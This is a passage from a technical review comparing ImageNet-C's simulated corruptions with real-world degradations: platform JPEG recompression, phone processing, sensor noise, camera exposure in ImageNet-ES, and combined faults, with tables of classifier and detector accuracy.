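According to YAMLE's copy of the code, ImageNet-C uses qualities of 25, 18, 15, 10 and 7 for its five severities. Real files are much better. Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025), in *TrueFake*, sent 60,000 pictures through each of three platforms and estimated the quality of what came back. Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, collected 9,646 copies of 162 viral images from the web. If all these numbers refer to the standard table, the divisors compare as follows:

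| Files | JPEG quality | Divisors relative to the standard table |
|---|---|---|
| X (formerly Twitter) | 87 | 0.26 |
| Telegram | 85 | 0.30 |
| Facebook | 61 to 92 | 0.78 to 0.16 |
| Copies of viral images | Mostly 70 to 95 | 0.6 to 0.1 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 25 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 3 | 15 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 7 | 7.1 |

ImageNet-C's mildest setting rounds 2.6 times as coarsely as Facebook's harshest, and its severity 5 rounds 24 times as coarsely as Telegram. The versions for smaller pictures compress less harshly. At 32 pixels, JPEG quality runs from 80 down to 40, and the first severity, at quality 80, would be normal on a website.

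Cameras are harder to place on this scale. The standard's table is only an example, and camera makers often design their own, so a camera's "fine" setting has no exact equivalent among the 100 quality levels. The quality level of a web copy also reflects only its most recent save, so a file saved at quality 95 may closely preserve the damage from an earlier save at 60.

The size of the picture when it is compressed probably matters as much as the compression quality. ImageNet-C applies JPEG compression, as it does noise, after shrinking the picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so each 8-pixel block covers a 28th of the width. A camera compresses the picture before it is shrunk. If the file is 3,000 pixels high, shrinking it to 224 reduces each block to about 0.6 of a pixel, which averages away most of the blocking. Facebook reduces wide pictures to 720 pixels, which leaves blocks of about 2.5 pixels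 after they are shrunk to 224 for a classifier. Blocks as large as those in ImageNet-C would appear in compressed thumbnails or in small objects cropped from larger pictures.

### Compression on top of compression

The "clean" ImageNet photographs were already JPEG files when researchers collected them from the web. Recompressing a JPEG with the same table and the same block positions changes almost nothing, because its weights are already multiples of the divisors. But ImageNet-C shrinks and crops the photographs first, so the new blocks don't line up with what remains of the old ones.

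Hendrycks and Dietterich also lightly compressed every picture when saving it, so a picture with simulated JPEG faults has been compressed at least three times, and one with simulated noise at least twice. The last save alters the noise. The weakest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C gives each brightness weight a random error of about 14 levels. If the final save used quality 85, where the divisors for the finest patterns are around 30, it would round roughly three quarters of those errors to zero and enlarge most of the rest. A tester who runs the corruption code directly and skips the save gets noise slightly different from that in the published files.

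Earlier compression can also reverse the result of a test, as happened with AI-image detectors, which judge whether a picture is a photograph or the output of a generative model. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examined a benchmark whose real photographs were JPEGs. One detector appeared to improve when the testers compressed every picture at quality 50. Its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random generated picture as more suspicious than a random real one, rose by 0.022. When the testers first re-encoded every picture at quality 95, the rise was only 0.011, and nearly all of that came from one generator, BigGAN, whose small, enlarged pictures reacted unusually to compression.

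ImageNet doesn't have this bias, since photos of dogs and lighthouses are equally likely to be JPEGs. But its "clean" images are already compressed, so the difference between clean and corrupted scores measures only the effect of additional compression.

### One scene, five phones

*Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) helps show how much real differences in file format matter to a classifier. The researchers mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a dark room and used each to photograph the same 1,537 pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks. MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, classified the photos with the same weights throughout.

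The model's accuracy was similar on all five phones, between 59% and 64%. But for 14% to 17% of the pictures, it was right on at least one phone and clearly wrong on another. Cidon and colleagues call this share the *instability*. The model could also label two shots taken a second or so apart on the same untouched phone "bubble" and "water bottle", though its labels disagreed much less often within a phone than between phones.

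To separate the causes, they took the RAW images from the two phones that supply them and varied one step at a time in software:

| What varied | Versions compared | Accuracy (%) | Instability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality | 100, 85, 50 | 54.0, 54.3, 54.5 | 7.6 |
| File format | JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF | 53.9, 53.9, 55.2, 54.4 | 9.7 |
| Software standing in for the ISP | ImageMagick, Adobe Photoshop | 54.8, 50.0 | 14.1 |

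Lowering the JPEG quality from 100 to 50 didn't reduce accuracy, which fits the argument that shrinking a full-size photograph removes most of the damage. But the prediction changed between right and wrong for one picture in 13. Overall error can therefore match even when many individual predictions differ.

The ISP had the largest effect, and the table probably understates its lead, because instability cannot fall as more versions are compared, and the ISP test compared two versions while the file format test compared four. Part of the ISP effect is a difference in quality, though. Based on the two accuracies, the model was right only on ImageMagick's version for about 9.5% of the pictures and only on Photoshop's for about 4.7%. Neither program is a phone's ISP. The format test used each format's default compression settings, so its result reflects both the format and the strength of compression.

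HEIC files, the type of HEIF file that iPhones save, compress a still picture with a video codec. The codec predicts each block from its neighbours, varies the size of the blocks and smooths the edges between them, so its faults look more like smearing than like JPEG's grid. ImageNet-C has no equivalent corruption. WebP, a format common on websites, also predicts blocks from their neighbours, and detectors of generated images respond to it differently from JPEG. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) tested two versions of a detector on generated pictures and real photographs, with the photographs at JPEG quality 75. Compressing the generated pictures as WebP at quality 80, instead of JPEG at 75, lowered the detector's average score by 1.3 points in one version and 1.8 in the other.

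The way a device opened a file had very little effect on predictions. When Cidon and colleagues gave identical JPEG files to five other phones, the predictions differed for 0.64% of pictures because two of the phones decoded JPEG slightly differently. All five agreed when given PNG files, which need no JPEG decoding.

Compression and ISP software don't explain all of the disagreement between the two phones. Using RAW images and one common conversion for both removed only about 11.5% of it. The lenses and sensors still differed, and Cidon and colleagues suspect that phones process even their "RAW" files to some extent. Photographing a screen may also add patterns that photographing a real bottle would not.

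They then tried to reduce the disagreement through further training, by penalising the network when its responses to two versions of a picture differed. After ordinary further training on Samsung photographs, instability between the Samsung and the iPhone was 6.6% to 7.2%. Pairing each photograph with its real iPhone counterpart cut this to 3.9% at best. Pairing it with a copy whose colour, contrast and JPEG quality had been randomly changed cut it to 4.5%, and adding Gaussian noise cut it to 4.8%, although such noise resembles neither phone's processing.

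### What platforms do to a picture

On a website, JPEG compression is usually the last of several steps. *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025) describes a typical sequence of format conversion, resizing, enhancement and compression. Platforms don't publish their settings, as *Are Social Networks Watermarking Us or Are We (Unawarely) Watermarking Ourself?* (2020) notes, so researchers have to upload pictures and measure the files they get back.

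Dell'Anna and colleagues found that Facebook shrinks pictures wider than 720 pixels, X shrinks those wider than 1,200, and Telegram shrinks those taller than 800. X leaves pictures of up to 768 by 768 pixels unchanged. Facebook adjusts the compression quality to each picture, while X and Telegram each use a fixed quality setting. The average PSNR between the original and the returned picture was 36.2 dB for Facebook, 37.1 dB for Telegram and 39.3 dB for X.

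Measurements of how social platforms process images go out of date. *A Classification Engine for Image Ballistics of Social Data* (2016) reports that Twitter's size limit changed from 1,024 to 2,048 pixels during its experiments, and lists Twitter as recompressing every upload. *Encryption-then-Compression Systems using Grayscale-based Image Encryption for JPEG Images* (2018) found that Twitter recompressed only some uploads, such as 4:2:0 files of quality 85 or above.

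Reposting can also crop a picture. Roughly half the viral copies that Guillaro and colleagues aligned with a reference image had lost part of the frame, usually along one side. A crop shifts the picture relative to the block grid, so the next compression divides it into blocks at different places. To simulate reposting, they put a clean picture through up to five rounds. Each round has a 50% chance of cropping the picture, a 60% chance of resizing it and a 95% chance of compressing it, with the format and quality drawn from the distribution they measured on the web. The simulation therefore matches the measured formats and qualities statistically, but not necessarily the number or order of steps in a real picture's history. With each round, the scores that four AI-image detectors gave real and generated pictures overlapped more.

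Other reposting habits are harder to simulate. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) argues that predefined degradations reproduce only some aspects of screenshots and photos of screens. In *Beyond Artifacts*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) use random chains of screenshots, filters, stickers and transfers between computers and phones.

### Detectors on files that really passed through a platform

Most tests on files that were actually shared concern AI-image detectors. Dell'Anna and colleagues trained six detectors on unshared pictures. The table shows the percentage of faces generated by StyleGAN2 that each detector recognised as fake.

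| Detector | JPEG compression in training | Unshared | Facebook | Telegram | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50-ND | Yes | 100 | 85 | 93 | 100 |
| CLIP-D | Yes | 94 | 80 | 88 | 91 |
| MISLNet | Yes | 100 | 72 | 69 | 98 |
| R50-E2P | Yes | 99 | 66 | 48 | 48 |
| P2G | No | 93 | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| NPR | Not reported | 100 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

These faces are 1,024 pixels on each side, too small for X to shrink but large enough for it to recompress. So a single light compression at quality 87 was apparently enough to defeat P2G and NPR. That compression would be far milder than severity 1 in ImageNet-C.

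Dell'Anna and colleagues conclude that detectors suffer most when their training leaves out JPEG compression and resizing. The table partly supports this conclusion and is some evidence that simulated compression can prepare a model for real compression. But the six detectors also differ in design, and R50-E2P lost half its detections on X despite being trained on simulated JPEG. MISLNet also did worse than the table suggests, because on Facebook it correctly recognised only 41% of the real faces, down from 99%. The experiment lacks the most useful comparison, the same pictures recompressed locally at quality 87, so it can't show whether simulated compression would have predicted these scores or this ranking.

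The losses do not carry over to ordinary classifiers either. A detector relies on faint traces at the level of single pixels, which compression removes first, while a classifier can still recognise a dog by its outline. There is little evidence on ordinary classification. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (Ehrlich, 2021) describes earlier tests in which every model lost performance on low-quality JPEGs, but the compression was simulated. In their phone experiment, Cidon and colleagues used real cameras but tested compression in software.

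### Video

Video codecs such as H.264 store an occasional frame in full and describe most others as pieces of neighbouring frames, moved to a new position, plus a correction. If the codec blurs a face in one frame and uses too little data for the correction, the following frames copy the blur until a later correction or the next full frame repairs it. A simulation has to run a video codec to reproduce this, because applying JPEG to each frame separately creates new errors in every frame.

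In *Bridging the Gap*, Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025) imitated a platform's video compression and compared the result with real uploads. They posted a small set of videos to the platform, downloaded them and matched their bitrate by adjusting H.264's constant rate factor (CRF), where higher values mean stronger compression. For each video, they chose the lowest CRF from 21 to 50 that made their file no larger than the platform's. They then applied the average CRF for each resolution to other videos. Because this method matches file size, it reproduces the platform's compression artifacts only indirectly.

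Montibeller and colleagues took four networks that detect manipulated faces and trained each one further, either on videos that had been shared on a real platform or on emulated ones. They tested both versions on videos from the real platform. For Facebook uploads from 2021, the two kinds of training improved the detection of fakes by similar amounts. The same was true for YouTube, except that emulated videos helped less with one of the five types of manipulation. In that case, the networks trained on emulated videos were better at recognising unmanipulated videos, so the researchers suspect that the fixed decision threshold, rather than the emulation, caused the difference.

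New uploads in 2025 gave consistent results on BlueSky, but less consistent ones on Facebook and YouTube, where upload limits left at most 26 videos per resolution for estimating the CRF. When Montibeller and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of the older uploads, the estimate became stable only with 30 or more videos. These results show that emulated compression can largely replace real uploads as training data for this task. They didn't test whether using emulated videos for evaluation would also give the correct ranking of the four networks.

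## Are simulated corruptions as strong as real ones?

ImageNet-C grades the severity of each corruption from 1 to 5, but the grades have no common unit. Each grade sets a standard deviation for noise, a radius in pixels for defocus and a quality level for JPEG. To compare them, Becker and colleagues applied the corruptions to 5,000 pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, and measured how much each corrupted picture differed from its original.

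### Three measures of strength

One of their measures is PSNR. Another is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares two pictures $x$ and $y$ in small windows:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + k_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + k_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+k_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+k_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance between the two pictures. The small constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ prevent division by zero. The score is 1 when the two pictures are identical.

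The third measure is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). It passes both pictures through a trained neural network and measures the difference between the network's internal responses, using weights fitted to people's judgements of which pictures look alike. Despite the name, a higher LPIPS means the pictures are less similar.

| Corruption | PSNR in dB, severities 1 to 5 | LPIPS, severity 1 | LPIPS, severity 5 |
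|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3, 19.0, 15.8, 13.1, 10.6 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Defocus blur | 24.6, 23.6, 22.2, 21.4, 20.7 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| JPEG | 28.1, 27.2, 26.7, 25.5, 24.4 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Fog | 13.9, 12.9, 12.3, 12.2, 11.8 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Frost | 12.4, 10.6, 9.7, 10.3, 9.8 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Elastic transformation | 14.4, 12.8, 18.7, 18.6, 18.2 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

By PSNR, the strongest JPEG compression does less damage than the weakest Gaussian noise. By LPIPS it does more.

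Frost and the elastic transformation don't get steadily stronger as severity increases, and the settings in YAMLE's copy of the code suggest why. From severity 3 to 4, the weight of the frost picture stays at 0.7 while the photograph's weight drops from 0.7 to 0.65. This makes the combined image slightly darker, which can bring it closer to the original. However, LPIPS does rise at every step for frost.

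The elastic transformation combines local distortions with a random shift and skew of the whole image. In a 224-pixel-wide image, the shift and skew can move the program's three reference points by up to 22 pixels at severity 1 and 45 at severity 2, but only 4.5 at severities 3 to 5. PSNR compares pixels at the same position, so an intact but shifted object can score as poorly as a badly damaged one.

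PSNR is a poor guide to how hard a picture is to recognise. At severity 5, the brightness corruption has a PSNR of 9.4 dB, lower than that of the strongest Gaussian noise, although brightening leaves most shapes intact. Becker and colleagues present their measurements as descriptions of strength, not predictions of difficulty. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, used PSNR and SSIM to calibrate the severities of ten corruptions. Even so, at severity 5, three classifiers were 5% to 9% accurate under Gaussian noise and 47% to 54% accurate when patches of the picture were missing.

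The SSIM results of Becker and colleagues may be unreliable. They list an SSIM of 0.983 for Gaussian noise at severity 2, where PSNR is 19.0 dB. *A High-Quality Denoising Dataset for Smartphone Cameras* (Abdelhamed, Lin and Brown) reports an average SSIM of only 0.397 for noisy phone pictures with a similar PSNR of 19.7 dB. Differences in the pictures and types of noise probably don't explain so large a gap.

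### Detection under three families of faults

Becker and colleagues also tested object detectors on the degraded images, in a benchmark they call COCO-Degradation. It includes three types of degradation: 19 ImageNet-C corruptions (the standard 15 plus four extras), 24 distortions from research on how people judge image quality, and 16 simulated camera failures, such as a damaged sensor. They mainly used YOLOv10-m and ran three other detectors to see whether the trends held.

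At the same severity number, the ImageNet-C corruptions generally reduced detection accuracy more than the image-quality distortions. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the fact that ImageNet-C is meant to disrupt recognition, whereas image-quality researchers want a range of differences that people can see and rate.

The measurements for noise fit this explanation. The white noise used in image-quality research runs from 30.2 to 20.5 dB, so its strongest level falls between the first and second levels of ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise. Corruptions with the same name can also differ in strength. At severity 2, Gaussian blur measures 24.3 dB in the ImageNet-C version and 35.6 dB in the image-quality version, though the two are almost equal by severity 5.

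But some of the image-quality distortions seem not to have worked. Five of the 24, including impulse noise and colour shift, have a PSNR of 50 dB at every severity, the value Becker and colleagues list for practically unchanged pictures. Distortions that change nothing can't reduce a detector's accuracy, so these five would make the whole family look milder. The PSNR of the JPEG distortion, by contrast, falls to 0.5 dB, which would require a typical error of about 95% of the full brightness range, far more than JPEG compression causes.

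Becker and colleagues report that the simulated camera failures produced abrupt losses that the ImageNet-C corruptions represent poorly. The camera failures also have uneven severity scales. A tone-curve fault measures 14.5 dB at severity 1, 29.8 dB at severity 2 and 16.6 dB at severity 3, while a white-balance fault only moves from 29.9 to 27.3 dB over all five levels. The detection tests compare families at equal severity numbers, not at equal measured strength, so they can't show whether a camera failure is harder for a detector than an equally strong ImageNet-C corruption.

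### Real noise on the same scale

ImageNet-C's weakest Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.08, is about seven times as strong as the 0.0112 that Rim and colleagues estimated for their Basler camera. PSNR changes by 20 dB for every factor of ten, so the gap is

$$20\log_{10}\frac{0.08}{0.0112} \approx 17 \text{ dB}.$$

However, the Basler camera was at its lowest gain, and most cameras are noisier in dim light. For *RENOIR*, Anaya and Barbu (2014) photographed 120 dim, motionless scenes with two Canon cameras and a Xiaomi phone. They took a noisy picture at high ISO between two long exposures at low ISO, which served as nearly clean references. The noise averaged between 12 and 19 brightness levels out of 255, or 0.05 to 0.075 on a 0-to-1 scale.

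The SIDD phone pictures that Abdelhamed and colleagues collected are even noisier. The table lists average PSNR values, except for the Basler camera, whose value is calculated from the standard deviation.

| Pictures | Brightness scale | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Basler camera, lowest gain | Finished picture | 39.0 |
| DND, four consumer cameras | Finished picture | 30.0 |
| Canon T3i, ISO 3200 or 6400 | Linear | 27.4 |
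| Canon S90, ISO 640 or 1000 | Linear | 26.2 |
| Xiaomi Mi 3, ISO 1600 or 3200 | Linear | 23.5 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | Finished picture | 22.3 |
| SIDD, five phones | Finished picture | 19.7 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 2 | Finished picture | 19.0 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | Finished picture | 10.6 |

Real noise can therefore be as strong as severity 1 or 2. The noisiest Xiaomi picture was much worse, with a PSNR of 12.8 dB, slightly below the average for severity 4. But these pictures come from denoising research, so they keep noise that a phone would normally remove. SIDD also includes ISO settings up to 10,000.

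The LG G4 phone at ISO 800 is a less extreme example. Abdelhamed and colleagues list its noise constants as $a = 0.00298$ and $b = 0.00004$. With the same approximate tone curve used for the Basler noise, the standard deviation is 0.026 at half of full light and 0.047 in a shadow at 1%. These values are about a third and three fifths of the standard deviation at severity 1, before any denoising.

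Shrinking a picture for a classifier also changes the comparison, because it reduces noise. Going from 3,000 pixels high to 224 divides independent noise by about 13 and blotchy noise by about 4. This would reduce the typical SIDD noise of 0.10 to between 0.008 and 0.026, at most a third of severity 1. The vehicle camera that Elmquist and colleagues examined had even less noise after processing and downsizing, under a fortieth of severity 1.

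Even the weakest ImageNet-C noise is usually several times too strong for whole photographs from modern cameras. It is more realistic for a small object cropped from a dark photograph, because the software shrinks the crop much less or not at all.

### Does it matter if a test is too hard?

ImageNet-C's score adds up the errors at all five severities, so large differences at high severities can outweigh small ones at low severities. Suppose classifier A's error rate is 4 points lower than classifier B's at severities 1 and 2, the same at 3, and 10 points higher at 4 and 5. B gets the better score, even though A would suit someone whose pictures are never noisier than severity 2.

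Something like this may have happened in Kamann and Rother's segmentation tests, where removing one module helped a network under strong Gaussian noise but hurt it under weaker camera-like noise. The two noises were also different types, so strength may not be the only reason for the opposite effects.

Very strong corruption can also remove the information a classifier needs, and an image that no classifier can recognise doesn't help to compare them. *SwordBench* (2026), which evaluates methods for adjusting a network's internal representations, leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object.

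The usual reply is that the faults in a stress test need not be typical. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, presents the five levels as a way to test classifiers in depth, since real faults vary in intensity. Strong faults also make differences between classifiers easier to measure. Suppose realistic noise lowers one classifier's accuracy by 0.3 points and another's by 0.4. With 50,000 pictures, each score has a sampling error of about 0.2 points, so the difference would be hard to detect. If stronger noise lowers their accuracy by 10 and 15 points, the difference is obvious. For some faults, the existing range may even be too narrow. Becker and colleagues note that detectors can remain fairly stable up to severity 5 but fail sharply beyond it.

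This is a good defence of ImageNet-C as a way to rank classifiers, provided that they rank in the same order under strong faults as under realistic ones. Testers can partly check this by ranking the classifiers separately at each severity, and ideally also at a level below severity 1. If the order changes, the overall average is misleading. The defence doesn't extend to an error match, which requires faults of realistic strength.

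Matching the strength of a simulated corruption to a real one is hard when the real pictures have no clean versions for comparison. Software can estimate quality from a single picture, but Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, found that such estimates correlate weakly with classifier accuracy. Across all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in ImageNet-C, the rank correlations between four quality scores and the accuracy of three classifiers ranged from practically zero to 0.43. Giving simulated images the same average quality score as real photographs therefore does not guarantee that they will be equally hard to classify.

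### Several faults at once

Real faults often occur together, as in many photographs taken by blind people. In a dark scene, reducing one fault can worsen another. Suppose a handheld exposure of 1/15 of a second produces 8 pixels of motion blur and a signal 20 times as large as the shot noise. Shortening the exposure to 1/60 cuts the blur to 2 pixels, but the sensor gets a quarter of the light, so the signal is only 10 times as large as the noise. If the camera's denoiser then smooths more strongly, it removes some of the noise but smears detail. No single setting removes all three faults, and ImageNet-C never tests them together.

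When existing programs are combined, their order matters. In a camera, light blurs before the sensor adds read noise. If a program adds Gaussian noise of 0.08 first and then applies the weakest defocus blur, each new pixel averages 29 old ones and the noise falls to about 0.015. In the opposite order, it stays at 0.08. Combining corruptions also greatly increases the number of tests. ImageNet-C has 75 combinations of corruption and severity, but pairs of different corruptions, in both orders and at every severity, would make 5,250. The experiments in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) keep each corruption at one severity for this reason. COCO-Degradation's software can apply chains of faults, but Becker and colleagues report detection results only for single ones.

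In *SpaceDG*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) partly answer whether a tester could just add up the losses from single faults. They reconstructed indoor scenes in three dimensions, simulated nine faults in the rendered views, and asked AI models questions about distances, directions and the number of objects. One of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 49.1% on clean views, 42.1% on average with one fault, and 37.0% on six realistic mixtures of faults.

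The mixtures lowered the score by 12.1 points on average, compared with 7.0 for single faults. But low light alone reduced the score to 36.1%, slightly below the average for the mixtures. The model scored 33.5% without seeing any picture, so it had only 15.6 points to lose, and two faults that each lowered the score by 10 points could hardly lower it by 20 together.

*What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) provides a more direct comparison from robotics. It estimates how much the risk of failure would fall if one or both of two faults were removed from a robot's camera pictures. For OpenVLA, a network that controls a robot, the faults were altered lighting and an altered camera view. The estimated reduction in risk was 0.04 for removing the lighting fault alone, 0.19 for removing the view fault alone, and 0.86 for removing both, close to the 0.85 observed in tests.

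Compared with the clean picture, altering the view alone adds 0.82 to the risk, and altering the lighting alone adds 0.67. Altering both adds 0.86, far less than the sum of 1.49, because either fault is usually enough to make the robot fail. Fixing one fault at a time can therefore seem useless. For a second robot controller, $\pi_{0.5}$, which was sensitive mainly to blur, the effects of combined faults mostly did add up.

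## Do hardened classifiers hold up when the camera's settings are wrong?

AugMix and DeepAugment train a classifier on digitally altered pictures, which raises its score on ImageNet-C. Baek and colleagues tested whether these methods also help with badly exposed photographs, in which the sensor loses information before there is a picture to alter. They used ImageNet-ES, a set of 202,000 photographs that they took with a real camera while changing its settings and the room light.

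### A camera in a dark room

Baek and colleagues hung blackout fabric around a space of 1.5 by 1.5 by 2 metres and placed a Canon EOS RP camera one metre from a 55-inch television. The television showed 2,000 pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class selection from ImageNet. A computer controlled the camera and two ceiling lamps, which were either on or off, and software cropped each photograph to the displayed picture.

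Half of the pictures form a validation set, photographed at 64 manual settings. The other half form a test set, photographed at 27 manual settings that combine three values each of ISO (250, 2,000 and 16,000), shutter time (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second) and aperture (f/5, f/9 and f/16, where a larger number means a smaller opening). The camera also took five shots of each picture with auto exposure.

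This scene removes two of the usual side effects of changing camera settings. Nothing moves, so a slow shutter adds little motion blur, and the screen is flat, so a wide aperture leaves no background out of focus. The settings therefore mostly affect brightness and noise.

The range of brightness is enormous. Going from the lowest to the highest value multiplies the signal by 64 for ISO, by 250 for shutter time and by about 10 for aperture, since the light collected depends on the square of the f-number. Together,

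$$64 \times 250 \times \left(\frac{16}{5}\right)^2 \approx 164{,}000.$$

Whatever a picture's correct exposure is, at least 21 of the 27 settings will overexpose or underexpose it by more than a factor of two.

Camera settings that give similar brightness can produce different amounts of noise. A photo taken at ISO 16,000, 1/1,000 second and f/9 is about as bright as one taken at ISO 250, 1/60 second and f/5, because the higher ISO makes up for collecting only 1/54 of the light. Relative to the signal, its shot noise is $\sqrt{54}$, or about seven, times as large. ImageNet-C imitates noise and excess brightness, but none of its 15 corruptions imitates underexposure.

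### Hardening by fine-tuning

Baek and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in six ways, all of which included cropping, resizing and flipping. The basic digital changes were random colour shifts, inverting bright tones and reducing the number of brightness levels. For the versions with real captures, they replaced half of the training pictures with photographs from the ImageNet-ES validation set, leaving out photographs taken at settings that distorted the picture too much, as measured by LPIPS. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the same 200 classes.

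| Added to cropping and flipping | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Basic changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Basic changes, AugMix, DeepAugment | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Real captures | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Real captures, basic changes | 85.8 | 51.4 | 54.5 |
| Real captures, basic changes, AugMix, DeepAugment | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Adding AugMix and DeepAugment to the basic changes raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. A loss of 1.3 points on 1,000 different pictures is small, and the table has only one score per recipe. But adding them also lowered the ImageNet-ES score when training included real captures, from 54.5% to 53.7%. Across the six recipes, the rank correlation between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES is 0.03, so ImageNet-C would not have helped choose a recipe for this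 camera.

Real captures alone raised the ImageNet-ES score from 49.6% to 55.8%. They came from the same camera, television and room as the test photographs, so part of the gain may come from the network learning how this equipment renders a picture. The score on ImageNet-C, which does not involve this equipment, rose only from 51.0% to 51.8%.

### The hardened network that people can download

In the same paper, however, a hardened network did better than a plain one. Baek and colleagues also tested pretrained networks without further training, including the ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues had trained with AugMix and DeepAugment and released. Averaged over the manual settings, the hardened network scored 61.4%, against 50.2% for the plain ResNet-50. With auto exposure, it scored 53.3% against 32.2%. Clean accuracy can't explain these gaps, because the two networks differ by less than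 a point on the original pictures. ResNet-152, which is larger and has slightly better clean accuracy than the hardened network, scored only 54.3% over the manual settings.

Extra training data probably doesn't explain why hardening helped here and not in the fine-tuning experiment. The results table lists the hardened network as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million pictures, and the plain one as trained on ordinary ImageNet, but the ImageNet-21K label is probably a mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues treat ImageNet-21K pretraining as a separate method with its own network, and a copy of the ImageNet-C leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms lists the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix among networks trained on ordinary ImageNet. Even if the label is right, the extra data might not matter much. On a test of paintings, toys and other renditions, ImageNet-21K pretraining lowered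 ResNet-50's error only from 63.9% to 62.8%, while DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered it to 53.2%.

The amount of training is a likelier explanation. For DeepAugment, Hendrycks and colleagues made two distorted copies of the whole training set. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned on the 1,000 pictures of their validation set for 10 passes, 256 pictures at a time. If each pass covers every picture once, that is about 40 updates of the network's weights. The effect on ImageNet-C was correspondingly weaker: fine-tuning with the two augmentations removed about 12% of the errors, while the released network's mCE of 53.6% is 30% below the 76.7% of an ordinary ResNet-50. Brief fine-tuning may teach a network to tolerate certain corruptions without changing much else about how it recognises things.

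The fine-tuning experiment is better controlled, because every version started from the same weights and saw the same scenes. It shows that light hardening can raise an ImageNet-C score without helping against wrong exposure, but it doesn't show that full hardening fails. The released networks test hardening at full strength. However, they come from separate training runs that may differ in other ways, so AugMix and DeepAugment may not account for the whole 11-point gap. The comparison of released networks is still more relevant to someone deciding whether to download the hardened one, because it tests the network they would get.

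### Larger networks, and the trouble with auto exposure

The table below gives the accuracy, in per cent, of seven of the 11 networks that Baek and colleagues tested. The last column is for the single manual setting that worked best.

| Network | Clean | Auto exposure | Manual, average | Manual, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50, hardened | 87.0 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 84.0 |
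| ResNet-152 | 87.6 | 41.1 | 54.3 | 83.3 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3 | 62.0 | 66.2 | 86.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

The two largest networks, OpenCLIP-h and DINOv2-g, did best by a wide margin. Across the manual settings, they lost 15 to 17 points from their clean scores, while the plain ResNet-50 lost 36. OpenCLIP-h was trained on two billion captioned web images and DINOv2-g on 142 million selected ones. Both also differ from ResNet-50 in size and design, so the table doesn't show whether size, design or training data made them robust.

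EfficientNet-B3 beat the hardened ResNet-50 by 5 points, even though it has fewer than half as many parameters and no AugMix or DeepAugment training. A line fitted on the logit scale through the six ordinary ImageNet networks in the full table predicts about 56% for a network with the hardened ResNet-50's clean accuracy. The hardened ResNet-50 scored about 6 points above its prediction, a margin called effective robustness, and EfficientNet-B3 scored 8 points above its own. The line is imprecise because it is fitted to so few networks, so the direct comparison between the two ResNet-50s is better evidence about hardening.

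Eight of the 11 networks scored lower with auto exposure than their average across the 27 manual settings, even though most of those settings must be wrong by a factor of two or more. Baek and colleagues argue that auto exposure is designed to please people, and that networks do better with different exposures. Some of the photographs that ResNet-50 handled best were so pale that people had difficulty seeing what was in them.

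Another possible explanation is that the camera overexposed the picture. It measured light over the whole frame, so if the picture filled only part of the frame, the dark surroundings would have made the camera brighten everything. Turning on the ceiling lamps raised the plain ResNet-50's auto-exposure score from 30.0% to 34.4%, which fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it.

### Printed pictures under six lights

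Unlike a television, most objects only reflect light. For ImageNet-ES Diverse, described in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 plastic sheets and fixed them to a board 28 centimetres from the same model of camera. Two lamps, one on each side, gave six lighting conditions that differed in brightness and direction. The team photographed each picture under every condition with the same 27 manual settings and five auto-exposure shots, producing 192,000 photographs.

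The scores were far lower than on ImageNet-ES. Across the manual settings, the plain ResNet-50 was right 12.0% of the time and the hardened one 23.6%. With auto exposure, they reached 17.6% and 36.2%. Even DINOv2-g scored only 35.3% across the manual settings and 62.8% with auto exposure.

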